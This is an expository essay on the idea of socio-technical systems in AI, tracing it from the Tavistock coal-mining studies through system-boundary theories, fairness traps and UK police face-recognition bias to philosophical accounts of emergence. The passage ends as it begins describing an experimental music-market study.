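# Socio-technical systems in AI: how recommender and surveillance systems couple human behaviour to technical function

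## What "socio-technical" means and where the word comes from

A socio-technical system is one that needs both technical parts and human conduct, with the rules that guide that conduct, to do what it does. A coal mine is one, since cutting machines bring up little coal without crews who agree on who does what and when. A website that recommends videos is another. Social scientists call the guiding rules institutions, whether they are written, like a pay agreement, or unwritten, like a custom about who tidies up. In this sense, the word does not refer to organisations such as banks or ministries. The term "socio-technical" began in British coal mining around 1950. It now appears regularly in writing about artificial intelligence, where it has two meanings.

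Leslie, Burr and colleagues (2021) describe two senses of "socio-technical" in the glossary of *Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights, Democracy, and the Rule of Law*, a primer that the Alan Turing Institute prepared for the Council of Europe. The first covers systems that couple human behaviour to the workings of a technical system and so give rise to new functions "not reducible to either the human or technical elements". They call these functions emergent, meaning that the whole does something none of its parts does alone. The second covers systems "whose very existence, implementation, or effects implicate human political, economic, or social relations". The glossary doesn't name the two senses, but they can be called the "coupling sense" and the "relational sense".

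Leslie and colleagues illustrate the coupling sense with a video-sharing site. A machine-learning algorithm, which is software that finds patterns in data, goes through the viewing habits of thousands or millions of people and picks videos for each viewer according to what similar viewers watched. Leslie and colleagues call this socio-technical for two reasons. The algorithm depends on knowledge about its viewers, and its purpose is to keep them watching, which brings in advertising revenue. The software needs viewers to learn from, and nobody could sort through that many viewing histories without it.

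The example of the relational sense is police surveillance, and it is about power. A police force makes a political choice when it adopts surveillance equipment, and the people whom officials have historically chosen to watch feel the effects more sharply than everyone else. The example does not require cameras and officers to produce a new function together.

The two senses overlap but require different evidence. To show that a system is socio-technical in the coupling sense, someone has to identify a function that fails if either the people or the machinery is removed. The relational sense requires only some relation of power, money or standing that the system depends on or alters, and a critic may fairly wonder which technologies would fail that test. The video site passes both tests, since advertisers pay for the viewers' attention. Police surveillance plainly passes the relational test,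 but whether it passes the coupling test depends on how officers and the people they watch respond to it.

In the entry, Leslie and colleagues also claim that the technical system "restructures human behaviour" by intervening in what people do and think. That may be true, but it is a factual claim, so researchers have to test it case by case rather than assume it by definition.

### What happened in the coal mines

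The word "socio-technical" comes from the Tavistock Institute of Human Relations in London. *The story of socio-technical design* (Mumford, 2006) traces the institute to a group of therapists and researchers who had helped war-damaged soldiers return to civilian life and thought their methods might also improve industrial work. They founded it in 1946. Coal was then Britain's chief source of power, and the newly nationalised mines were doing badly. Eric Trist, a social scientist at the institute, recalls in *The evolution of socio-technical systems* (1981) that output was not keeping up with mechanisation, absence averaged 20 per cent, and men were leaving in large numbers for factory jobs.

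Mechanisation had changed how miners worked together. Previously, small groups had run a whole cycle of work themselves. The longwall method put a much larger group on one long coal face and spread the cycle over three shifts. Men on one shift undercut the coal by machine and broke it loose with explosives. The next shift shovelled it onto a conveyor and propped up the roof. The third moved the conveyor forward and extended the tunnels. Each man now had a single task, and his work could go wrong because of something another shift had done hours before.

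Trist and Ken Bamforth, a former miner training at the institute, described the consequences in a 1951 article in the journal *Human Relations*. *Sociotechnical Systems*, a Talking About Organizations podcast episode about the article, says the change of technology "tore apart" the existing social structure. Small groups had once coordinated their own work, but supervisors took over that role, and in Trist's account supervision became coercive.

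The founding article describes the damage but omits the evidence that miners could avoid it. Bamforth had first excited Trist with news from a South Yorkshire pit where Bamforth used to work. In a seam called the Haighmoor, better roof control had made a shorter face possible, and the men had gone back to working in groups that swapped jobs and shifts and needed very little supervision, this time with machinery. Absence was low, accidents were few and output was high. But the regional coal board was tightening management's control over the pits and feared that other miners would expect the same freedom. It stopped the research and objected to any mention of the Haighmoor in print, which is why the article leaves it out.

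Better evidence came later in the 1950s from the Durham coalfield. Trist, Higgin and colleagues, in *Alternative Work Organizations*, compared two longwall faces at neighbouring pits, in the same seam and with the same cutting technology. On the conventional face, 14 separate groups each had their own task and their own paynote, the record management used to calculate a group's wages. On the other face, which miners called composite, the whole team shared one paynote equally and rotated among tasks and shifts by rules it had made itself.

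| | Conventional face | Composite face |
|---|---|---|
| Men in the team | 38 | 41 |
| Separate paynotes | 14 | 1 |
| Cycles behind schedule at the end of the filling shift | 69% | 5% |
| Weeks run without losing a cut | 12 | 65 |
| Absence, as a share of possible shifts | 20.0% | 8.2% |
| Output, as a share of the face's estimated potential | 78% | 95% |

The output figures allow for the conventional face's poorer haulage; without that allowance, the face reached only 67 per cent. Most of the gap seems to come from each group's incentives. Cutters on the conventional face were paid by the yard, so they didn't mind leaving coal behind for the fillers to dig out. Fillers were paid by the ton and gave little thought to the men who would have to move their roof supports. Management paid extra for the clearing up, so nobody had much reason to complain. Work that one group made for another took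 up about a quarter of all the time at the conventional face and almost none at the composite face.

The comparison covers only one pair of coal faces. Trist and colleagues accept that it can establish the direction of the difference but not its size, and they expect the best conventional faces to outperform the worst composite ones. The composite face also differed in pay, job rotation and who gave the orders, and its men had picked their own team, so nobody can tell from the figures how much each of these contributed. The comparison is still some evidence against the view that machinery dictates a single way of organising the people who run it.

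Self-managing groups also worked in other industries. In 1953 weavers at the Calico Mills in Ahmedabad, India, heard the idea once through an interpreter and returned the next day with their own scheme. Results in the automatic loom shed beat expectations, yet no other mill in the city copied it. When Trist asked the leader of the city's textile union why in 1976, he blamed the other mills' owners for being unwilling to give up any of their power. The coal board's behaviour over the Haighmoor suggests a similar reluctance. Political relations of the kind that now define the relational sense of "socio-technical" determined what became of these experiments from the start, even though the Tavistock researchers had set out to study the fit between people and machines.

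Researchers disagree about how much autonomy the miners lost, and when. Trist held that the old group practices had disappeared as the pits mechanised. Allsop and Wray (2012), in *The Rise and Fall of Autonomous Group Working in the British Coal Mining Industry*, conclude instead that miners' groups kept a good deal of autonomy through successive changes in machinery and pay schemes. They argue that the groups finally lost it to full automation, which included surveillance systems that made the whole labour process visible.

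### Joint optimisation

At first the Tavistock researchers talked about finding the best match between people and equipment. In the 1960s Fred Emery, an Australian colleague of Trist's, recast the idea as joint optimisation while working on an industrial democracy project in Norway. The argument, as Trist reports it, is that a technical system follows the laws of the natural sciences, whereas a social system consists of people with their own purposes. Each needs the other to turn inputs into outputs, so a designer who perfects only one will get a worse result from the two together. For example, an engineer who lays out a mine for the greatest possible tonnage and only afterwards works out how to staff it may already have ruled out the layout that a self-managing crew could have run best.

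This required designers to give human and technical needs equal weight wherever possible, Mumford explains, and to let the employees who would use a system say what the human needs were. In 1976 Albert Cherns, an associate of the institute, set out nine principles for doing so. Cherns wrote that designers should specify what a group has to achieve and leave the group to decide how. The people who run into a problem should solve it, and information about a group's performance should reach that group before it reaches management. Design also never finishes, because conditions at work keep changing.

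In the 1970s, Mumford applied the approach in offices, helping clerks to reorganise their own work around new computer systems for invoicing and stock control. Interest faded in the harsher economy of the 1980s and 1990s, as companies turned to lean production, downsizing and cost cutting. The term has lasted better than the method. Baxter, in *Socio-technical Systems*, observes that the label now fits most systems, but that most developers still separate the social from the technical when they build them.

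### From workplaces to infrastructure and AI

Even the founders disagreed about how broadly the term should apply. Trist applied it to work groups, whole organisations and society at large, where he counted media and buildings as socio-technical too. In 1959 Emery proposed limiting it to organisations that depend directly on their material equipment for what they produce, excluding those concerned mainly with values, norms and power. By that rule a police force would probably not count, although Trist allowed that such organisations could contain smaller socio-technical systems, which might include a police camera room. The relational sense, by contrast, includes police surveillance because of the power involved.

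Historians of technology reached a broad view by a different route. Thomas Hughes, in *Networks of Power* (1983), traced the growth of electricity supply in the United States, Germany and Britain. He mostly wrote of "technological systems", but he counted utility companies, investors and regulation as parts of them along with the generators and power lines, which makes it hard to say where such a system ends. Ropohl (1999) applied the concept most broadly. *Philosophy of Socio-Technical Systems* takes it out of labour studies and proposes it as a way to describe and explain technology in general, with a formal model in which people and machines divide up the work of a single acting system. Ropohl dates the concept to the end of the 1950s, about ten years later than Trist does.

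The term entered AI policy as part of an effort to agree on vocabulary. The *Joint TTC Roadmap* (2022), from the EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council, a forum for officials from both sides, set out plans for shared definitions and described bias, robustness, safety, interpretability and security as "socio-technical characteristics". Presumably this is because nobody can judge these from the code alone. Whether a system is safe, for instance, depends partly on who uses it and for what.

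The definitions followed in 2023, in the EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council's *EU-U.S. Terminology and Taxonomy for Artificial Intelligence*, which covers 65 terms. The American side had proposed a one-line definition of "socio-technical system" about how humans interact with technology in the broader context of society. The final text uses the European definition, which treats technology and society as always part of each other, and technology as a process made up of social, political, economic, cultural and technical factors. The sources for this wording include Hughes and the sociologist of technology Wiebe Bijker, but no Tavistock authors.

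The term's different origins affect how it is defined. The 2023 entry does not mention functions that people and machines produce together, and it sets no goal for designers. It is close to the relational sense, while the coupling sense seems closer to Emery's joining of two unlike systems. People who use the word in AI policy may be drawing on studies of coal miners or on histories of electrification, often without saying which. Some researchers now want to include the idea in the definition of AI. Dahlke (2024), in *A.I. go by many names*, objects that the usual definitions focus on technical properties and neglect AI's social purpose.

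### Recommenders, feedback loops and police tools

A recommender system is software that chooses and orders items, such as videos, posts, songs or products, by predicting how a person will respond to them. It uses the person's past behaviour and that of similar people to estimate which items are most likely to get a click, a long viewing, a reply or a share, and puts those near the top. Companies call these measured responses engagement. They use engagement partly because it is easy to count, but it is an imperfect measure of satisfaction because people sometimes regret watching something they finished.

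Each response then goes back into the data, creating a feedback loop in which the system's output changes behaviour and the changed behaviour becomes its next input. Suppose a viewer watches a cookery video mainly because it was at the top of the page. The software records an interest in cooking and recommends more cookery videos. The viewing record does not show whether the viewer was already interested in cooking or became interested because of the video's placement.

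Recommender systems and systems used in policing differ in who the operator, user and subject are. The operator is the person or body that runs a system, the user is the person who uses it, and the subject is the person it is used on. A viewer on a video site is both user and subject. In policing, the force is usually the operator and an officer is the user, while the subject may be somebody walking down the street who doesn't know the system exists.

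Police forces use several kinds of tool. Predictive policing uses past records to forecast where crime will occur or who will be involved, and typically gives officers a map of small areas to patrol or a list of people with risk scores. Face recognition software converts a picture of a face into a set of numbers and looks for close matches among stored pictures, such as custody photographs or a watchlist of wanted people. It finds likenesses, so an officer still has to decide whether the match is right. Licence-plate readers are cameras that turn number plates into text and log the time and place of each passing car. Police can get an alert when a stolen car passes, or search the log, for as long as the force keeps it, to see where another car was recorded. Other software combines plate logs, camera footage, emergency calls and arrest records in a single search, so an officer with only a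 number plate may be able to find a name, an address and a list of known associates.

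## What belongs to the system and what surrounds it

A police face search needs software, stored photographs, rules about what counts as evidence, and somebody to judge the results. Anyone who calls it a socio-technical system has to decide which of these are part of the system and which surround it. The choice matters because people who test or repair a system rarely look for faults outside the boundary they have drawn.

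### Ropohl's model

Ropohl describes any system with four sets, written S = {A, F, K, P}. A contains the system's attributes, which are its inputs, outputs and internal states. F contains its functions, each of which links some attributes to others, as when a certain input in a certain state leads to a certain output. K contains the system's parts, and P contains the relations between them. A and F describe the system from outside, as a box that turns inputs into outputs, while K and P describe its inside. Any part may itself be a system with its own four sets, and the whole may be part of a larger system.

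Ropohl then states four laws:

1. A system is more than the set of its parts, mainly because the relations between them give it its character.
2. The structure of a system determines its function.
3. Different structures can produce the same function.
4. Nobody can describe a system completely at a single level of the hierarchy.

The second and third laws are compatible. A system's parts and their relations determine what it does, but a designer who starts from the function can still choose among structures. The two Durham coal faces fit the second law fairly well, since the same machinery gave different output when the working relations between the men differed.

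The third law explains how people and machines can share work. Ropohl starts from an "action system", which is a person, an organisation or a whole society that changes a situation according to goals. The system has to carry out physical work, handle the information that coordinates the work, and set the goals. Machines can take over many of the physical and information-handling tasks, and an action system that relies on both people and machines is a socio-technical system. Ropohl says that goal-setting is "of course" reserved for humans, but gives no argument for this.

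The person using a machine doesn't necessarily set its goals. A device can give anyone who has it the use of knowledge that only some people once had. In Ropohl's example, a pocket calculator lets its owner extract a square root without having learned how. Goals can be built into a product in the same way, so the people who use it, such as the viewers of a video site, may end up serving someone else's aims.

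The four sets do not determine what K includes. Ropohl thinks of systems as models that people make of real things, like maps. A map can be wrong, but two correct maps of the same town may show different things because their makers had different purposes. On this view, the boundary of a system depends partly on who is investigating it and why.

### A rule for drawing the line

In *Treating socio-technical systems as engineering systems*, the philosophers Kroes, Franssen and colleagues (2004) are wary of leaving so much to the investigator. They discuss a Massachusetts Institute of Technology working paper that treats law, politics and economics as part of an engineering system for some purposes and as outside influences for others, and they ask whose purposes these are. The omissions an engineer finds convenient often reflect how the professions have divided up the work, and that division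 may itself be causing trouble.

One rule for setting a system's boundary is to include anything that is necessary for its intended function and can be designed. In aviation, the atmosphere is outside the system because nobody designs it, even though aircraft need air. The airport's souvenir shop is also outside, because planes can fly without it.

Kroes and colleagues apply the rule at three scales. A landing-gear tyre works without anyone operating it, while an aeroplane needs a pilot. Civil aviation needs pilots, controllers and maintenance crews, and could not run as it does now without licences, laws and insurance. Of the three, only civil aviation is a socio-technical system in their sense, because it combines technical artefacts (designed objects with a practical function), human agents and institutions. Without the people and the rules, it is hard to say what makes a runway, a baggage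 belt and a booking system parts of one system. They distinguish their concept from the Tavistock one, and their rule includes no preference for self-managing teams.

People have different roles in relation to a socio-technical system. A pilot performs a task inside it that an autopilot could in principle take over. A passenger uses it, and Kroes and colleagues point out that replacing passengers with machines would be absurd. Designers and the people who set standards for them normally work from outside, though some people inside the system also redesign it while it is running. One person can have several of these roles. For example, a car owner who drives the car is both its user and a working part of it.

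The roles that Kroes and colleagues list don't correspond exactly to those of operator, user and subject. The viewer on a video site is both user and subject, and also performs a task within the system by supplying its data. A man whose face the police are searching for is only a subject. He performs no task, uses nothing and designs nothing, so he has none of the listed roles. A description based on what a system is for can easily leave out the people it is used on.

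### Why people make the system hard to design

A system that contains people is difficult to model. Engineers describe hardware by physical laws and by what each component does, but Kroes and colleagues find no agreed method for describing people. Sociologists and social psychologists mostly explain conduct by dispositions that roles and circumstances trigger, while economists assume that people choose whatever option seems to have the best expected outcome. A designer has to pick one of these approaches and connect it to a model of the hardware.

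Staff in a socio-technical system can be trained and instructed, but they also change procedures, find shortcuts and repair things their own way, so both they and the designers redesign the system. Kroes and colleagues conclude that "total design control" of such systems is doubtful.

They also admit that their rule works only where the function is clear. Everybody agrees what a tyre is for, but airlines, passengers, residents and governments may each have a different view of what an airport is for, and usually none of them can impose it on the rest. So at the top of the hierarchy, the boundary still depends on purpose, a dependence the rule was meant to limit. The rule is still useful there because it requires people to state the function before they argue about the boundary.

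Artificial intelligence adds to these difficulties because in older socio-technical systems only the people learned and adapted. *A sociotechnical system perspective on AI* (Kudina and van de Poel, 2024) restates a 2020 proposal by Ibo van de Poel, one of the Delft four, that AI systems have two more kinds of element, artificial agents and technical rules. Artificial agents are programs that adapt by themselves to input from their environment, though without intentions. Technical rules regulate how these agents interact with one another and with other technology, much as institutions regulate interactions between people. However, a clerk can understand an office rule and decide to break it, whereas a rule in code takes effect when the program runs.

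A recommender that keeps updating itself from clicks fits the description of an artificial agent well, while a face-matching program that changes only when its supplier issues a new version looks more like an ordinary artefact. In *AI, Control and Unintended Consequences*, van de Poel argues that self-learning makes AI systems harder to control than traditional socio-technical systems and more prone to unintended consequences. Van de Poel thinks that giving machines a capacity for moral reasoning, which some researchers hope will solve this, could well make the unintended consequences worse.

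### People and things in the same terms

Actor-network theory, a sociological approach that Bruno Latour helped develop, counts anything that makes a difference to what happens as an actor, rather than starting with a division into people, objects and rules. A driver may slow down near a school because of a sign, or because a speed bump would damage the car. Latour argued that a sociologist who studies the sign because it carries meaning, but ignores the bump because it is only concrete, will misunderstand why the traffic slows. He did not think that the bump wants anything, or that it alone determines what the driver does.

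This is a good way to find parts that a list of staff and regulations would miss. It can also show how an intention outlasts the people who had it, since the bump keeps slowing cars after the planners have left. But the definition of an actor doesn't include intention, so it can't distinguish an act from an event. A bolt that shears and a mechanic who skips an inspection can both ground a plane, but only the mechanic has broken a rule. Kroes and colleagues think that treating the two as similar points in a network hinders useful modelling.

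The Delft account allows that distinction, and also one between a fault and a misuse. If a screwdriver breaks when somebody uses it as a chisel, whether the tool or the user failed depends on what the tool was for, which its physical structure alone does not determine. But the account requires deciding in advance where intentions are found. It is also less useful for studying unintended effects, because its rule for inclusion starts from the intended function. Latour's approach seems better for discovering what takes part in an outcome, but some version of the Delft distinction is necessary to ask who intended the outcome or who should have known better.

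### More than a human in the loop

Two familiar ideas sound similar to the socio-technical system but cover less. Human-computer interaction is the study of how people use computers, for example whether they understand what a screen shows them. A "human in the loop" is a person who must check or approve a machine's output before it takes effect. Both ideas involve a person and a machine, but neither necessarily includes the institutions around them. Kudina and van de Poel say that research on human-computer interaction doesn't always pay attention to these institutions.

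They give the example of a government agency that uses an algorithm to look for welfare fraud. A civil servant who reviews each flagged case is a human in the loop. Whether the result is fair also depends on things that redesigning the screen would not change: whether the agency lets her depart from the algorithm's advice, whether it cares more about catching fraud or avoiding false accusations, and whether the citizen can supply further evidence or appeal to someone independent.

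### Five ways to draw the boundary badly

*Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) examines research that tries to make machine learning fair. Computer scientists routinely simplify a problem by treating part of it as a box with inputs and outputs. Selbst and colleagues argue that fairness is a property of whole systems, such as courts and employment, so researchers who put only the software in the box leave out what they want to measure. They describe five "traps" for these researchers, and their main example is scores that predict whether a defendant will miss a court date.

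The framing trap is a failure to model the whole system over which fairness is supposed to hold. A supplier may guarantee that a score, used with certain cut-offs, keeps racial disparity below some limit. But the score is only advice to a judge, so a guarantee about detention also needs a model of how the judge responds to it. Suppose the score recommends detention for 30 per cent of defendants in each of two groups. If the judge follows every recommendation for one group but releases a third of the defendants flagged in the other, the court detains 30 per cent of the first group and 20 per cent of the second.

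Designers fall into the portability trap when they move a tool to a setting other than the one they built it for. Selbst and colleagues describe French generators and light bulbs that failed in West Africa, where the engineers had not considered how villagers would share or pay for the power. British police checked for this risk with face recognition. According to *Operational Testing of Facial Recognition Technology* (2023), the Metropolitan and South Wales forces already knew from American tests that their algorithm performed well, but had it tested again under operational conditions and for three separate uses.

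The formalism trap is the mistake of thinking that a formula can capture everything people mean by fairness. Firing someone because of her race is illegal, while firing her for another reason may be legal, even though the outcome is the same. Definitions of fairness also conflict. Journalists at ProPublica called the COMPAS risk score unfair because its error rates differed between groups, while its makers called it fair because it was equally accurate across them. It is possible to prove mathematically that such definitions are incompatible, but not which one to use.

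The ripple effect trap is to assume that everything around a new tool will stay the same. Judges may defer to a score because it looks rigorous, or resist it as an intrusion. At sentencing, a score for dangerousness may lead them to neglect aims that have no score, such as rehabilitation. Lastly, designers fall into the solutionism trap when they never ask whether technology is the best answer. A court that wants fewer people in jail before trial could release those charged with non-violent offences, but no one who starts from the software will consider that option.

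The framing, portability and ripple effect traps are clearly errors about the system's boundary. The framing trap concerns what the boundary encloses, the portability trap where people move it, and the ripple effect trap how long it holds. The formalism and solutionism traps fit less neatly, because formalism is more a mistake about the measure than about what it applies to, and solutionism is a mistake about whether to build at all.

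Selbst and colleagues accept that no system boundary can include everything. They advise drawing it around at least one technical and one social element, and telling people which parts a claim of fairness covers. In *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021) similarly treat safety as a result of how machines, people, procedures and infrastructure interact.

*Misabstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (De Troya, Kernahan and colleagues, 2025) looks for such omissions in the Dutch public employment service's tender documents for software to match jobseekers with work. The service set no measure of how good the matches had to be. It wanted caseworkers to give feedback on matches but did not make clear whether they could see the reasons for them. The documents covered data protection but included no complaints procedure for jobseekers and did not mention discrimination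 law. Nobody had built the system yet, and the service may well have had a complaints office already, so the gaps are evidence of what a supplier could overlook, not of harm done.

### Three boundaries around a face-matching tool

British police use face recognition to search the custody photographs in the Police National Database. The tool's function could be to find similar faces, to supply a reliable lead, or to help identify an offender lawfully. Under the Delft rule, each function gives the system a different boundary, and each boundary allows different questions about it.

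| What is inside | Accuracy | Fairness |
|---|---|---|
| The algorithm | How often does a search return a wrong face or miss the right one? | Do these error rates differ between groups? |
| The algorithm and the examiner | How often does a wrong name reach investigators? | Does the examiner catch mistakes equally often for every group? |
| The investigation and its rules | How often do police question or arrest the wrong person? | Whose pictures do police search with, whose are in the database, and who can challenge a match? |

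Drawing the system's boundary around the algorithm alone allows the most exact answers. The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, tested the algorithm for the Home Office to assess its accuracy and how evenly it performs across demographic groups (NPL, 2025). The main figures come from a news report in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of such cases. When a search was for somebody not in the database, the tool at a lower setting still returned a match in 0.04 per cent of searches for white people, 4 per cent for Asian people and 5.5 per cent for Black people. These false positive rates depend on a setting that people choose, so even this result does not describe the software alone.

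If the system includes the examiner, those numbers are only a starting point. The Home Office (2025) states that specially trained operators in all police forces run the searches. Suppose, for illustration, that these examiners wrongly accept one in ten false matches, regardless of the person's race. The 550 false matches for Black people would lead to 55 wrong identifications and the 4 for white people to 0.4, which is far fewer mistakes but the same ratio between the groups. If examiners instead accepted one in five for Black people and still one in ten for white people, the ratio would double. The laboratory error rates measure only the algorithm, so determining which case is closer to the truth requires evidence on how officers use face recognition.

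The widest boundary includes the photographs and the rules. A false match can only name somebody who is already in the database, so the risk falls on people the police have previously taken into custody. *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, by Liberty Investigates, puts the number of custody photographs at more than 19 million. It also reports that forces successfully opposed a measure against the bias because it gave them fewer potential suspects. A test of the algorithm can measure how each setting affects each group, but it can't measure the forces' preference for more leads, which is a fact about the institution.

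Oversight is also relevant here. In a parliamentary answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Police* (2026), the policing minister said the Home Office first saw the National Physical Laboratory's initial findings on facial recognition in March 2024. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, learned of the bias only around the end of November 2025. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), its deputy commissioner said it was disappointing that nobody had told the regulator earlier, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and the police.

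Wider boundaries make a system harder to evaluate, because no single test covers a whole investigation and much of the evidence is scattered across police forces. Repairs can also be limited to the narrow boundary, the algorithm itself. The Home Office, quoted in Eastern Eye's *Home Office admits tech bias as facial recognition checks fail minorities*, said it had bought a new algorithm with no statistically significant bias. It also asked the police inspectorate and the forensic science regulator to review how forces use face recognition, a practice that a better algorithm would not change by itself.

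## Functions that no single part performs

A wide boundary makes a system harder to study, so it should include something that a narrower one would miss. In the coupling sense of "socio-technical", it includes a function that Leslie and colleagues say is irreducible to the human or the technical elements. Whether this is true depends on what a function is and what reducing one would require.

### Two meanings of "function"

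People often use "function" to mean what a thing is meant to do. Windscreen wipers are meant to clear water, and that is still their function when they are broken. *Function and Teleology*, a chapter in a companion to the philosophy of biology, describes etiological theories, which define a thing's function as whatever explains why it is there. For a designed object, the explanation usually includes someone's intention.

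In *Functional Analysis* (1975), the philosopher Robert Cummins uses "function" for what a part contributes to a larger system. An ability the part has within the system is its function, relative to an explanation of something the system can do, if the explanation adequately accounts for this partly by citing that ability. A worker on an assembly line can do many things, but his function is whichever of them helps explain how the line turns out its product.

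If somebody installs a device to prevent accidents but it can't prevent any, the device has a function in the intended sense but none in Cummins's. This is partly why Cummins leaves designers' intentions out of his account. He says the real and intended functions of social institutions and complex computers are likely to differ.

On Cummins's account, a whole has a function only as part of something larger. A video site's capacity to hold people's attention counts as a function when someone uses it to explain how the company earns advertising revenue. So a claim about new functions is strictly a claim about capacities that the whole has and its parts lack.

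### The argument for irreducibility

Leslie and colleagues do not argue for irreducibility in their glossary, but the obvious argument, where F stands for the function in question, goes like this:

1. The whole system does F.
2. The technology alone does not do F.
3. The people alone do not do F.
4. Therefore F is not reducible to the human and technical elements.

The conclusion doesn't follow from the premises, even if they are all true. The philosopher of biology Wimsatt (2006), in *Aggregate, composed, and evolved systems*, gives a counterexample from electronics. If an engineer connects a coil, a capacitor and a resistor to a voltage source in the right way, the current oscillates at a regular rate. No component does this by itself, yet the components and their arrangement explain the oscillation, and the engineer can calculate its frequency from them. When the resistance is low, the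 frequency is close to 1/(2π√(LC)), where L is the inductance of the coil and C is the capacitance.

The argument leaves out organisation. To be valid, it needs the further premise that F remains unexplained even given the people, the technology and all the relations between them. That is a much stronger claim, and the fact that neither the people nor the technology can do F alone is no evidence for it. Cummins even thinks that analysis into parts is most worthwhile when the parts' abilities are much simpler than the whole's and different in kind, because the organisation then explains more.

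A weaker claim still holds. Neither a description of the people alone nor one of the technology alone explains F, because an explanation needs both and the relations between them. The phrase "either the human or technical elements" in the 2021 definition allows this reading. This matters in practice because a thorough test of the software and a thorough survey of its users could both miss F.

A defender of irreducibility could reply that people are not like capacitors. Wimsatt borrows the biologist Richard Levins's distinction between composed systems, such as circuits, whose parts an investigator can fully describe in isolation, and evolved systems, whose parts have developed together and may be hard even to tell apart. A recommender and a long-time user look more like an evolved system. A psychologist who studied that user before her first visit to the site might have found few of the habits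 that its recommendations now rely on.

This is a good objection to explaining the system from parts studied in isolation. Wimsatt's remedy is to include more of the context, such as the viewer's history with the site, and to compare several ways of dividing the system up. This is harder, but it still explains the whole by its parts and their relations.

The dispute is partly about what "reducible" means. *Emergence, Reduction and Supervenience* points out that philosophers disagree about what counts as explanation, and therefore about what counts as reduction. If "reducible" means "explained by the parts in isolation", the original conclusion can stand, but then the oscillating circuit is irreducible too.

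### When a whole is more than a sum

Wimsatt finds it easier to ask when a whole is nothing more than the sum of its parts. A property of the whole is a mere sum, or aggregate, if it passes four tests:

1. It stays the same when someone rearranges the parts or swaps them for similar ones.
2. It changes only in amount, and not in kind, when someone adds or removes parts.
3. It stays the same when someone divides the system into groups of parts and puts it back together.
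4. The parts neither help nor hinder one another in producing it.

Mass, energy, momentum and net electric charge pass all four tests, but Wimsatt thinks such properties are rare. Volume fails the fourth test, because salt dissolved in water takes up less room than the salt and water did separately. Haemoglobin's oxygen-carrying also fails it, because the protein's four subunits take up and release oxygen more efficiently together than they would apart.

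Wimsatt calls a property emergent if it fails any of the four tests, since it then depends on how the parts are organised. Emergence in this sense is common, comes in different kinds, and is compatible with a complete explanation. The test results depend on what the investigator treats as a part, and Wimsatt concedes that the tests may not be fully independent.

A property of a system can look like the sum of its parts' contributions because the parts' arrangement has been kept fixed. Idealised amplifiers connected in a row multiply a signal by the same total amount in any order, but the order starts to matter once an engineer wires some of them side by side. Viewing figures can mislead in a similar way. A company can add up every viewer's minutes exactly, even though how long one person watches may depend on what thousands of others watched before.

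### Weak and strong emergence

Many philosophers use "emergence" in a more demanding sense. *Précis of Metaphysical Emergence* (Wilson, 2024) describes emergent things as dependent on lower-level things but partly autonomous from them. It is hard to explain how anything can be both.

Strong emergence gives the whole the greatest possible autonomy from its parts. In *Varieties of Emergence*, the philosopher David Chalmers calls a phenomenon strongly emergent if truths about it cannot be deduced, even in principle, from truths about the lower level. In Timothy O'Connor's version, the emergent property also acts directly on the parts, with a power that does not come from theirs. Bedau (1997), in *Weak Emergence*, accepts that this is logically possible but finds it "uncomfortably like magic". Bedau also doubts that science needs strong emergence, since its philosophical defenders kept citing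 the same few papers, most then about 25 years old.

Bedau's alternative is weak emergence. A system's "microdynamic" is the rule by which its parts change from one moment to the next. A state P of the whole system is weakly emergent if it can be derived from the microdynamic and the system's external conditions, including its starting point, but only by simulation. Simulation here means applying the rule again and again until P appears.

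Bedau's example is the Game of Life, which runs on a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. At each step a dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours were alive, and a living cell dies if fewer than two or more than three were. One starting pattern of five cells, the R pentomino, produces an irregular, spreading mass of shapes. The rule determines every step, but Bedau knows of no way to find out whether the pattern grows for ever except to run the game.

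*Strengthening Weak Emergence* reports an objection that Bedau's weak emergence is a notion about knowledge, because it depends on what someone can derive. Bedau had already answered that even a calculator with unlimited powers would have to simulate the system. Chalmers uses "weak emergence" more loosely, for whatever is unexpected given the rules, and that clearly depends on the observer's expectations.

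| Kind of emergence | What it requires | Oscillating circuit | R pentomino's growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependence on organisation | The property fails at least one of the four tests | Yes | Yes |
| Weak | It follows from the parts and rules, but only by simulation | No, because a formula gives the frequency | Yes, as far as anyone knows |
| Strong | It does not follow from the parts and rules, even in principle | No | No |

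### A calculator, a traffic light and a recommendation

Whether either half of a system performs a function F alone depends heavily on how one describes F. Someone uses a pocket calculator to find that the square root of 1,849 is 43. If F is extracting the root, the argument's premises are false, since the calculator does nearly all the work and a patient person could do it on paper. But perhaps she wants to fence a square field of 1,849 square metres and has never learned to extract roots. If F is finding the length of a side, she needs the calculator for the arithmetic, but she has to pose the problem herself. The premises are now true, but the explanation is short: she chooses the calculation, the calculator performs it, and she applies the answer.

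A traffic light lets two streams of cars take turns at a busy junction. The lamps only change colour, and drivers alone would have trouble keeping order in heavy traffic. Explaining the turn-taking requires the timer, the drivers, and the rule that red means stop. The rule is an institution, which the argument's division into people and technology leaves out. Replacing one competent driver with another changes nothing, but rewiring the lamps to show green to both streams at once would be dangerous. Drivers who go through on green trust the cross traffic to stop, so a light that only half the drivers obeyed might well be worse than no light.

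A recommender system can base its recommendations on other people's choices. Suppose Ana and Ben have watched the same twenty chess videos, and Ben has also watched one about repairing clocks. The software detects the overlap and offers Ana the clock video. Ben has not recommended anything and may never have heard of Ana, and the software needs no information about clocks. The viewing records, the measure of similarity and the rule for ranking videos together fully explain the recommendation.

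What millions of people end up watching is hard to explain. Each choice changes the records used for later recommendations, so the overall pattern may depend on thousands of small accidents. This is a plausible case of weak emergence, unless a formula can predict the pattern without simulating the process.

### Eight histories of the same music market

An ordinary market runs only once, so nobody can check whether a hit song would have succeeded a second time. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) ran several versions of the same market in parallel. They built a website where visitors could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download them for free. Between October 2004 and March 2005, 14,341 people took part in two experiments, most of them from a website popular with American teenagers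 and young adults.

The researchers drew the bands at random from the paying members of a music-hosting site and removed any that toured widely or already had a large audience. They then showed the list to a student radio DJ and a music editor, who recognised none of the bands or songs.

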